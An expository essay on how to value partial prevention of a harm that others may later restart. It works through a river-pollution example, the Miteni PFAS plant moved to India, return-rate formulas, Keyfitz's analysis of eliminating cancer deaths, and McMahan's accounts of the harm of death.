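# What partial prevention of a harm is worth when others could later cause it

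## The question and the terms it needs

In moral philosophy, the problem of partial prevention is how much good someone does by stopping a harm that others could later restart. Suppose a chemical plant discharges waste into a river, and the water makes 1,000 people downstream ill every year. The owner closes the plant and the illness stops. But customers still want the chemical, other firms know how to make it, and one of them may later open a similar plant on the same river. The question is how much good the owner did by closing the plant.

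Counting 1,000 cases a year for ever is tempting, but counting nothing is about as tempting once we consider the other firm. Choosing one of those figures, or one in between, depends on questions that philosophers have mostly debated separately: what it is to cause something, how to compare an act with its alternatives, and whether people are responsible for what others would have done in their place. The same problem arises when a country gives up a dangerous weapon that others can still build, and when humanity escapes extinction in one century but could still face it in the next.

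### A plant that came back

One recent case is a near match. Miteni, a company in Trissino in northern Italy, made PFAS, a family of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment and in the human body. About 350,000 people live in the area whose water it contaminated, and in June 2025 a court in Vicenza convicted former executives of causing environmental pollution, as Liva, Tommasoli and colleagues (2025) reported in the Guardian. The plant had closed years earlier. According to IJ4EU's *Factories on the run from Italy to India*, a cross-border journalistic investigation, the company went bankrupt in late 2018, and in 2019 an Indian firm, Laxmi Organic Industries, bought machinery, patents and technical documents from it. Workers dismantled the equipment, shipped it to Lote Parshuram in the state of Maharashtra and reassembled it. Production resumed in 2024–2025.

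A similar plant did operate again for a while, but nobody has yet established that it caused the same damage. India's environment ministry told parliament that the plant's treatment systems were working and that samples from November 2025 met the permitted limits, according to The Indian Express' *Ratnagiri plant with machinery from Italy firm operating within consented standards*. The ministry acknowledged in the same reply that no specific environmental regulation bans making PFAS, so meeting the limits may not show much. In March 2026 a state minister said that the plant had made 31.37 tonnes of PFAS and had stopped in the last week of December 2025, after protests, according to The Hawk's *Maha*.

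The Italian case has two complications that the imaginary plant doesn't. PFAS already in the groundwater stay there after a closure, whereas the illness in the example ends the day the plant shuts. The closure also put the means of restarting production up for auction, at a price of €4.63 million according to The Indian Express. In the example, the other firm builds from scratch, and how the owner closes the plant doesn't affect how easily the firm can do this, unless stated otherwise.

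### Three ways for prevention to be partial

Prevention can be partial in time, in the number of victims, or in probability. Over the ten years after the owner's decision, his plant would have made 10,000 people ill. If the other firm opens an identical plant after five years, the closure prevents 5,000 cases, and the prevention is partial in time. If the other firm instead opens at once with a plant half the size, which makes 500 people ill each year, the closure still prevents 5,000 cases over the decade, because it protects half of the victims throughout. If there is a 50% chance that the other firm opens at once at full size, and otherwise no firm ever opens, the closure prevents either none of the cases or all 10,000, and the average weighted by their chances is again 5,000.

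These scenarios differ despite their equal totals. After the ten years are over, a five-year delay prevents no more cases, while a plant half the size still means 500 fewer cases a year. The gamble is the only scenario in which the owner might have closed his plant to no effect. When a harm moves, as it may have done from Veneto to Maharashtra, a closure that protects one town and exposes another prevents only the difference in the number of victims between the two. Most actual prevention is probably partial in all of these ways at once.

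The weighted average in the gamble is an expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft that he marked as very rough. Suppose an act has a one-half chance of saving twenty people and a one-fifth chance of killing five. Its expected value in lives is 10 minus 1, or 9.

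Parfit also explains why expected value should guide a choice even though that choice may not produce the best result. Floodwater is rising in a mine, and ten men are in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are five, five and nine, so the rescuers ought to close the third gate, even though they know that one of the other gates would save all ten. Parfit calls closing the third gate subjectively right, meaning right given what the rescuers have reason to believe, and objectively wrong, meaning wrong given all the facts. The owner of the plant is in much the same position, because when he decides he can only estimate whether another firm will come, even if a historian could establish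 thirty years later whether one did.

### Measuring the closure against what would have happened

Every figure so far compares what happens given an act with a baseline, which is what would have happened without it. The difference in value between the two is the act's counterfactual impact. (Cases of illness stand in for value here, though strictly the comparison should be of people's welfare.) The baseline may differ from the present. If inspectors were going to shut the plant a year later anyway, the owner's decision prevented about 1,000 cases at most, however long the river then stays clean. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which the comparison reverses the verdict. An enthusiastic bystander pushes past the paramedics and revives an injured person, but damages the person's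 spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery, so although the act looks like saving a life when considered alone, its effect compared with the baseline was a spinal injury.

Some writers prefer to measure from how things stood before the act. *What it means for an event to harm*, for example, defends a causal account of harming and adopts this historical baseline instead of the counterfactual one. For the plant, the historical baseline would be the 1,000 cases in the year before the closure, even if the owner had already ordered filters that would have halved that number. The counterfactual baseline takes the filters into account, and the rest of this report uses it.

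The other firm is a later cause, meaning an agent or event that could bring about the same harm after someone has prevented it once. A later cause can also be a natural event, such as a flood that breaks open an old waste pit. The return rate is the chance per year that a later cause brings the harm back, given that the harm has not yet returned.

Whether the return of a harm undoes its earlier prevention depends largely on whether the prevention led to the new cause. If the other firm opens only because the owner's closure has left it his customers, it substitutes for him, completely if it takes over all of his harmful production and partially if it takes over some. But suppose the other firm was always going to build, and its plant would have made 1,000 people ill each year in addition to the owner's 1,000. There would have been 2,000 cases a year without the closure, and there are 1,000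 with it. The closure therefore still prevents 1,000 cases a year, even though the river is dirty again.

When the later cause depends on the closure, the benefit of closing has two parts. The interim gain is the welfare gained between the closure and the opening of the second plant. The lasting gain is the welfare gained because the second plant never opens, or opens smaller or cleaner than the first. A short formula based on the return rate combines the two. An owner who merely delayed the harm produced only an interim gain. One who also made the market less attractive to later owners, for example by publishing what the waste does to people, may have produced both.

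Two further terms come from the philosophy of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) begins with David Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it, then gives a problem case. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The first assassin plainly caused the death, but the dictator would still have died without her. In preemption, as this is called, one cause produces an effect that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. The plant may be a case of preemption before it closes. While the owner supplies the market, the other firm doesn't carry out its plans, and his waste sickens people whom the other firm's waste would otherwise have sickened.

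In overdetermination, by contrast, both causes operate together and each is enough for the effect. In Parfit's example, two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would be fatal. In the river version, two plants run at the same time, and each discharges enough to make the same 1,000 people ill. Closing one helps nobody until the other closes too.

Lewis later allowed for causes that only change how likely an effect is. The encyclopedia's example is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. If someone turns a dial that makes an explosion much more likely, and the bomb goes off, that person is a cause of the explosion even though it might have happened anyway. The same goes for making a harm less likely. If the owner tears out the foundations and sells the site for housing, he can be a cause of the river staying clean without guaranteeing it.

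Someone can therefore cause an illness without making the victim worse off, and philosophers disagree about which of the two harming requires. On the counterfactual comparative account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event is harmful overall for someone only if it makes things go worse for that person than they otherwise would have gone. This seems to imply that a polluter who causes an illness harms no one if someone else would otherwise have caused the same illness.

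### Three candidate answers

One answer to the question about the plant is cancellation, the view that the closure had no value if another firm will bring the harm back. This view fits best when the substitution is complete and immediate. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, takes such a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, can take a job in chemical weapons research, and he knows that another scientist will do equivalent work if he declines. Taking the job makes no expected difference, and by the same reasoning, neither does refusing it.

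In a looser kind of cancellation, someone infers "what I do makes no difference" directly from "the problem will still exist, whatever I do". Venkatesh counts this as faulty reasoning, since a problem can be more or less severe. He also describes partial substitution. Under tradable emission permits, a household that cuts its emissions frees permits for firms elsewhere to use. But some emissions need no permit and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground, so saving a tonne at home probably lowers the total by more than nothing but less than a tonne. To defend cancellation for the plant, someone has to show either that the other firm fills the whole gap at once or that postponing a harm does not make it smaller.

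The interim answer is that the closure was worth only the healthy years before the second plant opened. With a gap of five years, that comes to 5,000 cases prevented. This answer assumes that the harm is sure to return at its old size and that an act matters only through its effects.

Dropping either assumption leads to the last of the three answers, that more than the interim gain remains. Dropping the certainty of return doesn't change how worth is measured. If the other firm might never come, the closure has some chance of a lasting gain, and that chance has an expected value. Dropping the other assumption is a larger step. It means holding that the owner did something worthwhile by ceasing to poison people, even if a rival opened the next morning and no one was healthier for it. A reader could easily accept one of these grounds and reject the other.

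### What the world gains and what the owner deserves

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is how much better the world is because the plant closed. The second is what the owner deserves credit for and what he had reason to do. 80,000 Hours emphasizes the first question, with the aim of getting more good done, no matter who does it.

Suppose that the owner could close the plant only if his bank wrote off a loan, and the bank agreed. If either had refused, the plant would have kept running, so each has a counterfactual impact of 1,000 cases a year. Their impacts add up to 2,000, though only 1,000 people a year escape illness. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total value, and favours the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory that averages what each participant adds over all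 the orders in which they might have joined. The owner adds nothing if he joins before the bank and 1,000 if he joins after it, so his share is 500, as is the bank's.

This has some appeal as a way of dividing credit, but it could mislead the owner if he took it as advice, because once the bank has agreed, what he does next determines whether 1,000 people a year fall ill.

A cruder division has a longer history in moral philosophy. In *Dilemmas*, Carter introduces this "share-of-the-total" view with two friends who together save 100 lives and take credit for 50 each. The philosopher Leif Wenar appears to rely on something like it when he asks whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child's life, given that other people invented the net and the child's mother chose to use it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post written in reply,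 treats this reasoning as an elementary error. That is right if the question is what difference the donation made, but Wenar asked about credit, and the mother does seem to deserve some of it.

Blame and outcomes are also separate questions. Neither of Parfit's two gunmen made the victim die any earlier, and Parfit concludes that neither harmed him in the morally relevant sense. But he holds that if each meant to kill and did not know about the other, each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense, because each had reason to believe that he would be harming the victim. What the gunmen deserve is a further question. On one view that Parfit describes, blame and desert depend only on what people intend and try to do, so each gunman is as guilty as a successful murderer. (Parfit himself rejects desert, and holds only that if it existed, it could not depend on luck.) On the rival view, blame and desert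 depend partly on the harm a person actually caused, so one would have to work out which shot killed the victim.

Reasons for acting are even more contested. Venkatesh describes two convictions that most people hold and that conflict in cases like George's. One is that people ought to join in collective efforts to make things better, and the other is that it matters very much what difference one's own act would make. Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, notes that even consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, may think it matters whether a person takes part in an undertaking that makes a difference, including when that person's own part is redundant. An owner who knows that a rival will replace him at once, in full and on the same stretch of river, can be sure that closing will leave nobody healthier. Whether he still has a reason to close is a separate question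 that counting cases of illness cannot settle.

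## Calculating what prevention is worth when the harm may return

If the owner knew that another firm would open an identical plant in exactly five years, he could multiply five by 1,000 to get the number of illnesses prevented. Usually he will have only a return rate, the chance each year that a firm starts up to serve his old customers. The formula for turning that rate into an expected number of illnesses is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing its inputs.

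### A constant return rate

Let d be the number of people the plant makes ill each year, h the return rate, and T the number of years we count. For simplicity, we first assume that h is constant, that the old plant would have run for all T years if the owner had kept it, and that the new plant, once open, runs until the end of the period.

In any given year the closure prevents d illnesses only if the river is still clean. With a return rate of 0.1, the river has roughly a 90% chance of getting through one year, a 90% × 90% chance of getting through two, and so on. For a risk that runs continuously, the chance that the river is still clean after t years is e^(−ht), where e is a constant of about 2.718. That comes to 37% after ten years and 14% after twenty. Multiplying d by this chance at each moment and adding up the results from now until T (in calculus, integrating d·e^(−ht)) gives:

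Expected illnesses prevented = d(1 − e^(−hT))/h

For the plant, with d = 1,000, h = 0.1 and T = 50, this is about 9,900 illnesses prevented, roughly a fifth of the 50,000 that would be prevented if the harm never returned. Counting beyond fifty years adds little. Even with no end date the total is only d/h, or 10,000, because the average wait for the second plant is 1/h, or ten years. Almost all of the 9,900 is interim gain. The river has a 0.7% chance of staying clean for the full fifty years, which accounts for only about 340 of the illnesses prevented.

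The factor e^(−ht) has the same form as the discount factor that economists use to give later benefits less weight. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of human extinction is an indispensable part of the discount rate, so a greater threat weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. In the river example, an illness in year thirty is as bad as one in year one, but the factor is smaller because the closure is unlikely to still be preventing illness by then.

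The return rate should include only returns that happen because of the closure. A rival that would have built a plant even if the owner's had stayed open does not reduce the 50,000.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

The owner doesn't know h. Perhaps he thinks the market for the chemical is equally likely to be active, with h = 0.2, or inactive, with h = 0. The closure prevents about 5,000 illnesses in the first case and 50,000 in the second, for an average of 27,500. Putting his average rate of 0.1 into the formula instead would wrongly give 9,900 again.

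The discrepancy arises because the number of illnesses prevented falls very steeply as h rises from zero, then flattens out. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number prevented by about 4,900, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 increases the number by about 40,000. A curve with this shape is convex, which means the average of the results is at least as high as the result at the average (Jensen's inequality). So the owner has to work out the illnesses prevented at each rate and then average the results. The effect is smaller when there is less uncertainty about h. If h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average is about 12,500 illnesses prevented.

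How much this matters depends on the time horizon. Over ten years, the estimate is about 7,200 illnesses prevented for the lively-or-dead market and 6,300 for a known rate of 0.1, which is a small difference. Over 500 years, the estimates are 252,500 and 10,000. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from the chance that no firm ever comes back. The owner probably has less evidence for that chance than for any other number in the calculation, since a few years without a returning firm aren't enough to tell a return rate of zero from a very low one. I would trust the claim that the closure prevents at least several thousand illnesses more than any figure that depends on the distant future.

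Clean years are some evidence that the market is dead. A lively market would have had only a 14% chance of leaving the river clean for ten years, so after ten clean years the probability that the market is dead rises from 50% to 88%, and the owner's average return rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.024. The return rate in a lively market hasn't changed, but the owner now has good reason to think the market isn't lively. For the same reason, someone who tracks returns across many closures will see the rate fall over time, even if each site has a constant rate of its own. An estimate based on the first few years will then be too pessimistic about the sites that are still clean.

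### Three shapes of harm

The formula treats T as a fixed date after which the harm would have stopped anyway. A delay reduces the total harm only if there is such a date.

Suppose an old waste pit by a river will burst once and make 1,000 people ill, and someone shores it up so that it bursts five years later than it would have. The number of illnesses is still 1,000. Anyone who stops counting in year four will wrongly record 1,000 illnesses prevented, because the pit hasn't burst yet.

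When a continuing harm has a fixed end date, however, delaying it permanently prevents part of it. If a law will ban the chemical fifty years from now, a plant that reopens after five years can run for only forty-five, so the delay prevents 5,000 illnesses.

The end of a continuing harm can also move with its start. For example, the equipment may wear out after twenty years of use, or the plant may exist to process a fixed stock of ore. A five-year delay then only postpones the twenty years of pollution, and 20,000 people fall ill whether the pollution starts now or later. In this case, the closure reduces the expected total only because the second plant might never open. If the chance that it never opens is 50%, the closure prevents an expected 10,000 illnesses, however long the delay.

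The same events can have more than one of these shapes, depending on the unit used to count the harm. Suppose the bursting pit makes people ill for the rest of their lives. If we count new cases, the harm is a single event, and delaying it doesn't reduce the total. If we count years of illness, it is a continuing harm that ends when its victims die, so a five-year delay spares each of them up to five years of illness. Whether a postponed harm is also less bad in some other way for those who enjoy the interval is a moral question that counting doesn't settle.

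### When the closure changes the return rate

The owner can affect the return rate h, which the calculations so far have treated as set by the market. If he publishes what the waste does to people, or if regulators treat his closure as proof that the industry can manage without such plants, h may fall. If he leaves behind customers who will pay high prices, it may rise. The second plant may also be cleaner or dirtier than his. With h = 0.1, the river stays clean for an average of 9.93 years out of fifty, and the second plant runs for the other 40.07. In each of those later years, the closure reduces the harm by the difference between the two plants, or increases it by that amount if the second plant is dirtier.

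| After the closure | Return rate | Illnesses a year from the second plant | Illnesses prevented over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Other firms follow the owner's example | 0.05 | 1,000 | 18,400 |
| A competitor rushes into the gap | 0.3 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| The second plant is cleaner | 0.1 | 500 | 30,000 |
| The second plant is dirtier | 0.1 | 1,500 | −10,100 |

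Halving the return rate prevents about 8,400 more illnesses, nearly as many as the closure alone prevents. Making the second plant half as harmful prevents far more, because it prevents illnesses during the forty years when the closure alone would prevent none. The last row shows that closing the first plant can make more people ill over the fifty years than leaving it open, which happens if the second plant is more than about 25% dirtier than the first.

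A single closure could well raise the return rate at first and lower it later, because high prices attract competitors at once while a precedent takes time to spread. If the rate is 0.3 for three years and 0.02 from then on, the closure prevents about 14,400 illnesses, even though the river has a 59% chance of being dirty again within those three years. An owner in that position has a strong reason to concentrate his efforts on the first three years.

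### Successive risks

The river may also face more than one threat. Suppose it stays clean for fifty years only if no rival builds a plant and the old waste pit holds, and that these two events are independent. Let s1 be the chance that no rival builds and s2 the chance that the pit holds. The chance of avoiding both threats is s1 × s2, so raising s1 by x adds x × s2.

The value of keeping rivals away depends on how likely the pit is to hold. Suppose the chance of keeping rivals away (s1) is 50% and the chance that the pit holds (s2) is 20%, so the river has a 10% chance of escaping harm. A campaign that raises s1 to 70% adds only 4 percentage points, because the pit will probably burst anyway. If engineers have already relined the pit and raised s2 to 90%, the same campaign adds 18 points. Each safeguard is worth more when the others are more likely to hold. *High risk, low reward* applies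 similar reasoning to threats in later centuries, and argues that pessimism about humanity's survival lowers the value of reducing existential risk.

The rule favors improving the weakest point. A ten-point improvement on rivals would add 2 points (10% × 20%), while the same improvement on the pit would add 5 (10% × 50%). Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give a starker example in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). They prove that the best way to divide a budget depends on the chance of surviving each risk divided by how much that chance improves per dollar. Money should go first to the risks with the lowest ratio.

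People don't do this very well. In the researchers' first experiment, 783 American participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three possible disasters to maximize the chance that none would occur. They rightly gave more to the risks where money was more effective, but they spread it too evenly, giving too little to the risks with poor odds of survival. In a simple rule that the researchers fitted to the choices, survival odds had a weight of 0.97, but matching the best allocations required a weight of 3.63. However, the tasks included some very bleak odds, and favoring the worse risk matters much less when the odds are good. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the worse one is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the better one.

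When the effects of two safeguards multiply, the two together also add more than the sum of what each would add alone. With the river at 10%, the campaign against rivals would add 4 points by itself and the relining 35, but together they add 53. Dividing the extra 14 points between them raises the same problem as the example of the owner and his bank.

### Curing cancer

Demographers have long dealt with a version of this problem. Anyone whom a doctor saves from one cause of death will later die of another, so the harm is certain to return and only its timing is uncertain. Campbell (1961) recounts in *The Relationship Between Cancer and Tuberculosis Mortality Rates* that in 1902 the government statistician of New South Wales showed that a fall in tuberculosis deaths in certain age groups had been almost exactly balanced by a rise in cancer deaths. This suggested that replacement might be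 complete, but the combined death rate from the two diseases within age groups did not stay constant in the following years.

The classic treatment is *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), which begins with two opposite answers. The first is that a cure for cancer would avoid 350,000 American deaths in the next year and lower the death rate by nearly 18%. The second is that there would eventually be as many deaths as before, because everyone dies of something, and people spared from cancer would die of other causes such as heart disease. Keyfitz called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. The two answers match the tempting answers about the plant, full value and no value, but apply to a whole population.

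Keyfitz's solution is that the benefit of a cure depends on how soon the people saved would die of something else. If a cure averted 30,000 cancer deaths in a month, only about 24 of those people would die of other causes by the end of that month. But deaths from other causes would climb as more of them reached the ages at which heart disease is common. For American men at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would add 2.265 years to life expectancy, or about 3%. In a population of stable size and age structure, the death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so the death rate would also fall by about 3% in the long run, rather than the 18% implied by a simple count of cancer deaths.

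The figure of 2.265 years comes from a cause-elimination life table. The demographer takes the death rates from each cause at each age, sets the rates for one cause to zero, keeps the other rates unchanged, and recalculates how many people survive to each age. The gain is the resulting increase in life expectancy. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, cautions that the results are a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

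Total elimination is rare, so Keyfitz wanted a measure for small improvements as well. Write l(a) for the chance of surviving from birth to age a. If death rates fall by 1% at every age, l(a) becomes l(a) raised to the power 0.99. For small changes like this one, life expectancy rises by H percent, where

H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da ÷ ∫ l(a) da

The integral in the denominator is life expectancy. In the numerator, −ln l(a) is the risk of death accumulated up to age a, weighted by the share of people still alive. Demographers call H entropy because the formula has the form of Claude Shannon's measure of information. Vaupel and Yashin (1987), in *Targeting lifesaving*, derive the same result and describe H as a measure of how much ages vary in a population.

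A constant death rate gives H = 1, so a 1% cut in the rate adds 1% to life expectancy. The same holds for the plant with no end date, whose value is d/h, where a 1% cut in the return rate adds about 1%. If everyone lived to exactly 75 and then died, H would be 0, and lowering the death rate slightly would add nothing to life expectancy. Real populations fall in between. For American men, H fell from about 0.33 in 1930 to 0.21 in 1964, as deaths became concentrated in old age, when a person who escapes one cause of death soon dies of another.

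H also splits into a part for each cause, because the chance of reaching any age is the product of the chances of surviving each cause. For American men in 1964, the part for cancer was 0.0302, compared with 0.0840 for heart, circulatory and kidney disease and 0.0012 for tuberculosis of the lungs. Keyfitz proposed these numbers as a guide for medical research. If the same money could eliminate a small fraction of either of two causes, it should go to the one for which that fraction multiplied by the cause's part of H is larger. Compared with a count of deaths, which favours causes that kill many old people, H gives more weight to causes that kill the young, because people saved when young would live longer before dying of something else.

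These figures also reflect the product rule. Between 1930 and 1964, tuberculosis's share for men fell from 0.0194 to 0.0012, while cancer's rose from 0.0186 to 0.0302. Cancer's rise may partly be due to cancer becoming more common, but surviving cancer also added more years of life as other causes of death receded. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports that in Japan, the gain from eliminating cancer deaths rose from 2.02 years in 1965 to 3.84 in 1995 for men, and from 1.98 to 2.76 for women.

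*Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used data from 185 countries to estimate that eliminating cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69 would add 1.16 years of life worldwide. The gain would be 1.44 years in the most developed countries and 0.76 in the least developed, although the probability of such a death was only slightly higher in the most developed countries (6.64% compared with 5.93%). The paper gives competing causes of death as one explanation, along with differences in detection and diagnosis, and warns that data from poorer countries are less reliable.

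Other recent estimates for cancer are not far from Keyfitz's. Gandjour (2021) calculated in *The price of curing cancer* that a cure would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth in Germany, or 2.66 years for the average person now alive. Discounting future years at 3% per year reduces the 2.66 to 1.03. The OECD estimates in *Understanding cancer's impact on individuals, health systems and society* that cancer lowers life expectancy in its mostly wealthy member countries by nearly two years, although cancer accounts for a quarter of deaths before the age of 75. The OECD's model covers only fourteen types of cancer, which cause about three-quarters of cancer deaths, so the full figure is presumably higher.

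Eliminating a single cause of death can still yield a large gain. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* examines a district where HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis were killing large numbers of young adults. At the peak of the epidemic, in 2004–2007, eliminating the two diseases would have added 10 years to the life expectancy of fifteen-year-old men and 14.7 years to that of women the same age. The gains were this large because most of the victims would otherwise have lived for decades. By 2017–2018, after deaths from both diseases had fallen, the gains were 3.0 years for men and 2.7 for women.

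All these calculations assume that people saved from one cause face the ordinary risk from the others. Keyfitz thought they would more often be frailer than average, so he treated his figures as upper limits. The German analysis *Years of life lost* also describes the assumption as unrealistic, but reports that the error can go in either direction. People who die of chronic lung disease probably had a raised risk of heart disease as well, while those who die of skin cancer may have had a lower risk than average from other causes, because skin cancer is more common among the well-off, who tend to live longer.

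Keyfitz also raised a more serious possibility, that cancer and heart disease are only different effects of the ageing of cells. Eradicating either would then make little difference, and research should target ageing instead. The two diseases would be like two firms supplying the same customers. If an owner closes one plant, the demand for the chemical remains and another plant can meet it. Targeting ageing would be like finding a harmless substitute for the chemical, which would remove the reason to open another plant.

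## What a harm-free interval is worth

The engineers who shored up the old waste pit delayed its burst by five years, but the burst still causes 1,000 illnesses, so their work may seem to have done no good. According to temporal neutrality, welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, so an illness in year five is as bad as the same illness in year one. If equally many people fall ill for equally long, the total harm is the same, and postponing it has no value.

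In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) makes a similar claim about postponing human extinction. He argues that, from an impersonal perspective, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. People can reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, but he treats this as a local and personal concern. The philosopher Cholbi describes Lenman's position as the view that extinction can be bad only from the perspective of a particular generation.

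The argument nearly works for the pit. Someone who spends a month ill in year five has as many healthy months overall as someone who spends a month ill today. But the argument also requires the later harm to affect as many people and be as bad for each of them, and five years can change both. Some residents will move away or die of something else before the pit bursts, and the count stays at 1,000 only if newcomers take their places. Doctors may learn to treat the illness, the town may find other water, or the pit may never burst.

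When the harm is death, the argument fails even if none of that happens, because it leaves out the years people live before they die. A person who dies in five years instead of now lives five more years, and under temporal neutrality those years count as much as any others.

### Saving someone who will soon die anyway

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the classic statement of the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. On this account, a rescue is worth the good life the person has between the death it prevents and their actual death.

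In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a young man called Joe. A bus kills him, and an autopsy finds a disease that would have killed him within two months. Schmoe, who is older but healthy, dies in the same way. If a bystander could have pulled only one of them out of the way, it seems she should have chosen Schmoe, because he had more life to lose.

Joe's mother might not accept that her son lost so little. Everyone would have called it a tragedy if the disease had killed him two months later, so she might ask how it can be less bad that a bus killed him even sooner. McMahan answers that Joe did suffer a terrible misfortune, the loss of his whole future, but that the bus and the disease were jointly responsible for it. The same reasoning applies to rescues. Only pulling Joe away from the bus gives him two months, and only curing his disease gives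 him nothing because the bus still kills him, but doing both gives him decades.

Another of McMahan's cases seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the charge of the Light Brigade, a soldier named Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer. If he hadn't, another soldier, Boris, would have done so seconds later. Few people would say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan suggests that to judge how bad a death was, we should imagine that the whole chain of causes leading to it had not happened. Without the battle, neither soldier would have threatened the officer, whereas Joe would still have been ill without the bus. McMahan's proposal is a tentative sketch, and it depends on a distinction between causes and background conditions that he doesn't try to analyse.

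McMahan recommends a different comparison for a rescuer deciding what to do. She should ask what would happen if she broke the chain at the point where she can. A comrade who knocks Ivan's rifle aside gives the officer a few more seconds, while a general who calls off the charge gives him the rest of his life. So we can pity the officer for losing fifty years and still think the comrade's help was worth very little to him.

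### What the rescued person has at stake

On the simplest version of the deprivation account, ten good years are worth the same to anyone who would have them. McMahan objects in *Early Death and Later Suffering* that the worst time to die would then be just after a person begins to exist. A 28-week-old fetus would lose more by dying than a teenager. He adds that the Global Burden of Disease study, which uses this version but counts lives only from birth, implies that saving some very premature babies takes priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

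McMahan's alternative, set out in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, is the time-relative interest. On this account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is connected to herself at the time she would receive it. The connections include memories, beliefs, desires and character traits that persist in the same brain. An adult looking ten years ahead has strong connections of this kind, and a fetus has almost none. Postponing an adult's death by ten years is therefore worth about as much on this account as on the simple one, but the same ten years count for much less at the start of life.

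The account has an odd consequence for partial rescues. Suppose a newborn has an infection that will kill her this week unless doctors treat it, and also a heart defect that will kill her painlessly when she is ten. Treating the infection gives her ten good years. But a ten-year-old has a much stronger interest in growing up than a newborn, so the treatment also replaces a small misfortune with a large one. Someone who wanted only to minimise the misfortune of death would let her die this week.

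That would be a mistake. Her death at ten would be bad only in comparison with the adult life she would miss, and she misses that life just as completely if she dies now. It is worth preventing this kind of comparative harm by giving the victim what she would otherwise lack, which here means repairing her heart, but not by making sure she never has anything to lose. Likewise, a town may lose more when its river becomes dirty again if people opened swimming clubs and fisheries while it was clean, but that is no reason to have kept the river dirty.

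The point doesn't extend to harms that are bad in themselves. In McMahan's case Suffering Later, doctors can save a fetus, but it will then have only a few weeks of mild pleasure and some years of neutral existence, followed by months of intense suffering before death. McMahan believes they ought not to save it. If the newborn's heart defect would kill her slowly and in agony, we would have to weigh that agony against her ten good years.

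The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that time-relative interests can give a person conflicting reasons at different times. In his example, a woman of 30 might have reason to ensure that she has a painful treatment at 90 so that she lives to 95, but at 90 she will have reason to refuse it. McMahan replies that this example is impossible because it requires her to remember her youth at 95 but not her recent past, and any memory that lasts from 30 to 95 must also exist at 90. He concedes that a change of religious belief might produce such a conflict, but thinks it can be rational to frustrate an interest one will have later. That may be right about prudence, but it is less helpful to a rescuer, who gets different answers depending on the point in the patient's life from which she assesses the patient's interests.

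### When the later victims are different people

If the pit holds for a century and then bursts, everyone who drinks from the river today will already be dead, and the victims will be people who are not yet born. An example from McMahan suggests that moving a harm from living people to future people who will exist anyway achieves nothing by itself. If someone sets a time bomb that injures a child a hundred years later, the child's interest in avoiding injury counts, because the child would have existed without the bomb.

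A delay is harder to value when it affects who exists. If a disaster that would have emptied a valley is postponed, any children born there during the delay exist only because of it. They may die young when the disaster comes, but if their short lives were good, the delay was no worse for them than never having lived. People still disagree about whether those good years count in favour of the delay.

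Derek Parfit held the No-Difference View, according to which it makes no moral difference whether a benefit makes an existing person better off or goes to someone who would not otherwise have existed. McMahan asks us to compare two acts that require the same sacrifice from the agent. One saves a 60-year-old stranger, who then lives to 80. The other ensures that a child who will live to 80 is born instead of a different child who would have died at 60. Each adds twenty good years to the world, but he thinks most people would see a stronger reason to save the stranger, who has an interest in those years now. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, report a similar case from the economist Partha Dasgupta, a choice between saving a person who will live fifty more happy years and creating someone who will live fifty equally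 happy ones.

McMahan thinks this difference shrinks, perhaps to very little, when the harm is suffering rather than lost benefits. Sparing an existing person great pain doesn't seem much more important than ensuring a pain-free person is born instead of one who would suffer as much. If so, replacing one set of victims with another matters less for a painful disease than for an early death.

### A ten-year postponement on three views

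Suppose gas is building up under a lake and will painlessly kill everyone in the valley below, and nobody will live there again. Engineers can't stop the gas from escaping, but they can hold it back for ten years. The valley has 1,000 residents. During the ten years, 100 of them will die of other causes and 100 children will be born, both at a steady pace, so the population will stay at 1,000. Each year of a resident's life contains 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, for a net value of 1.

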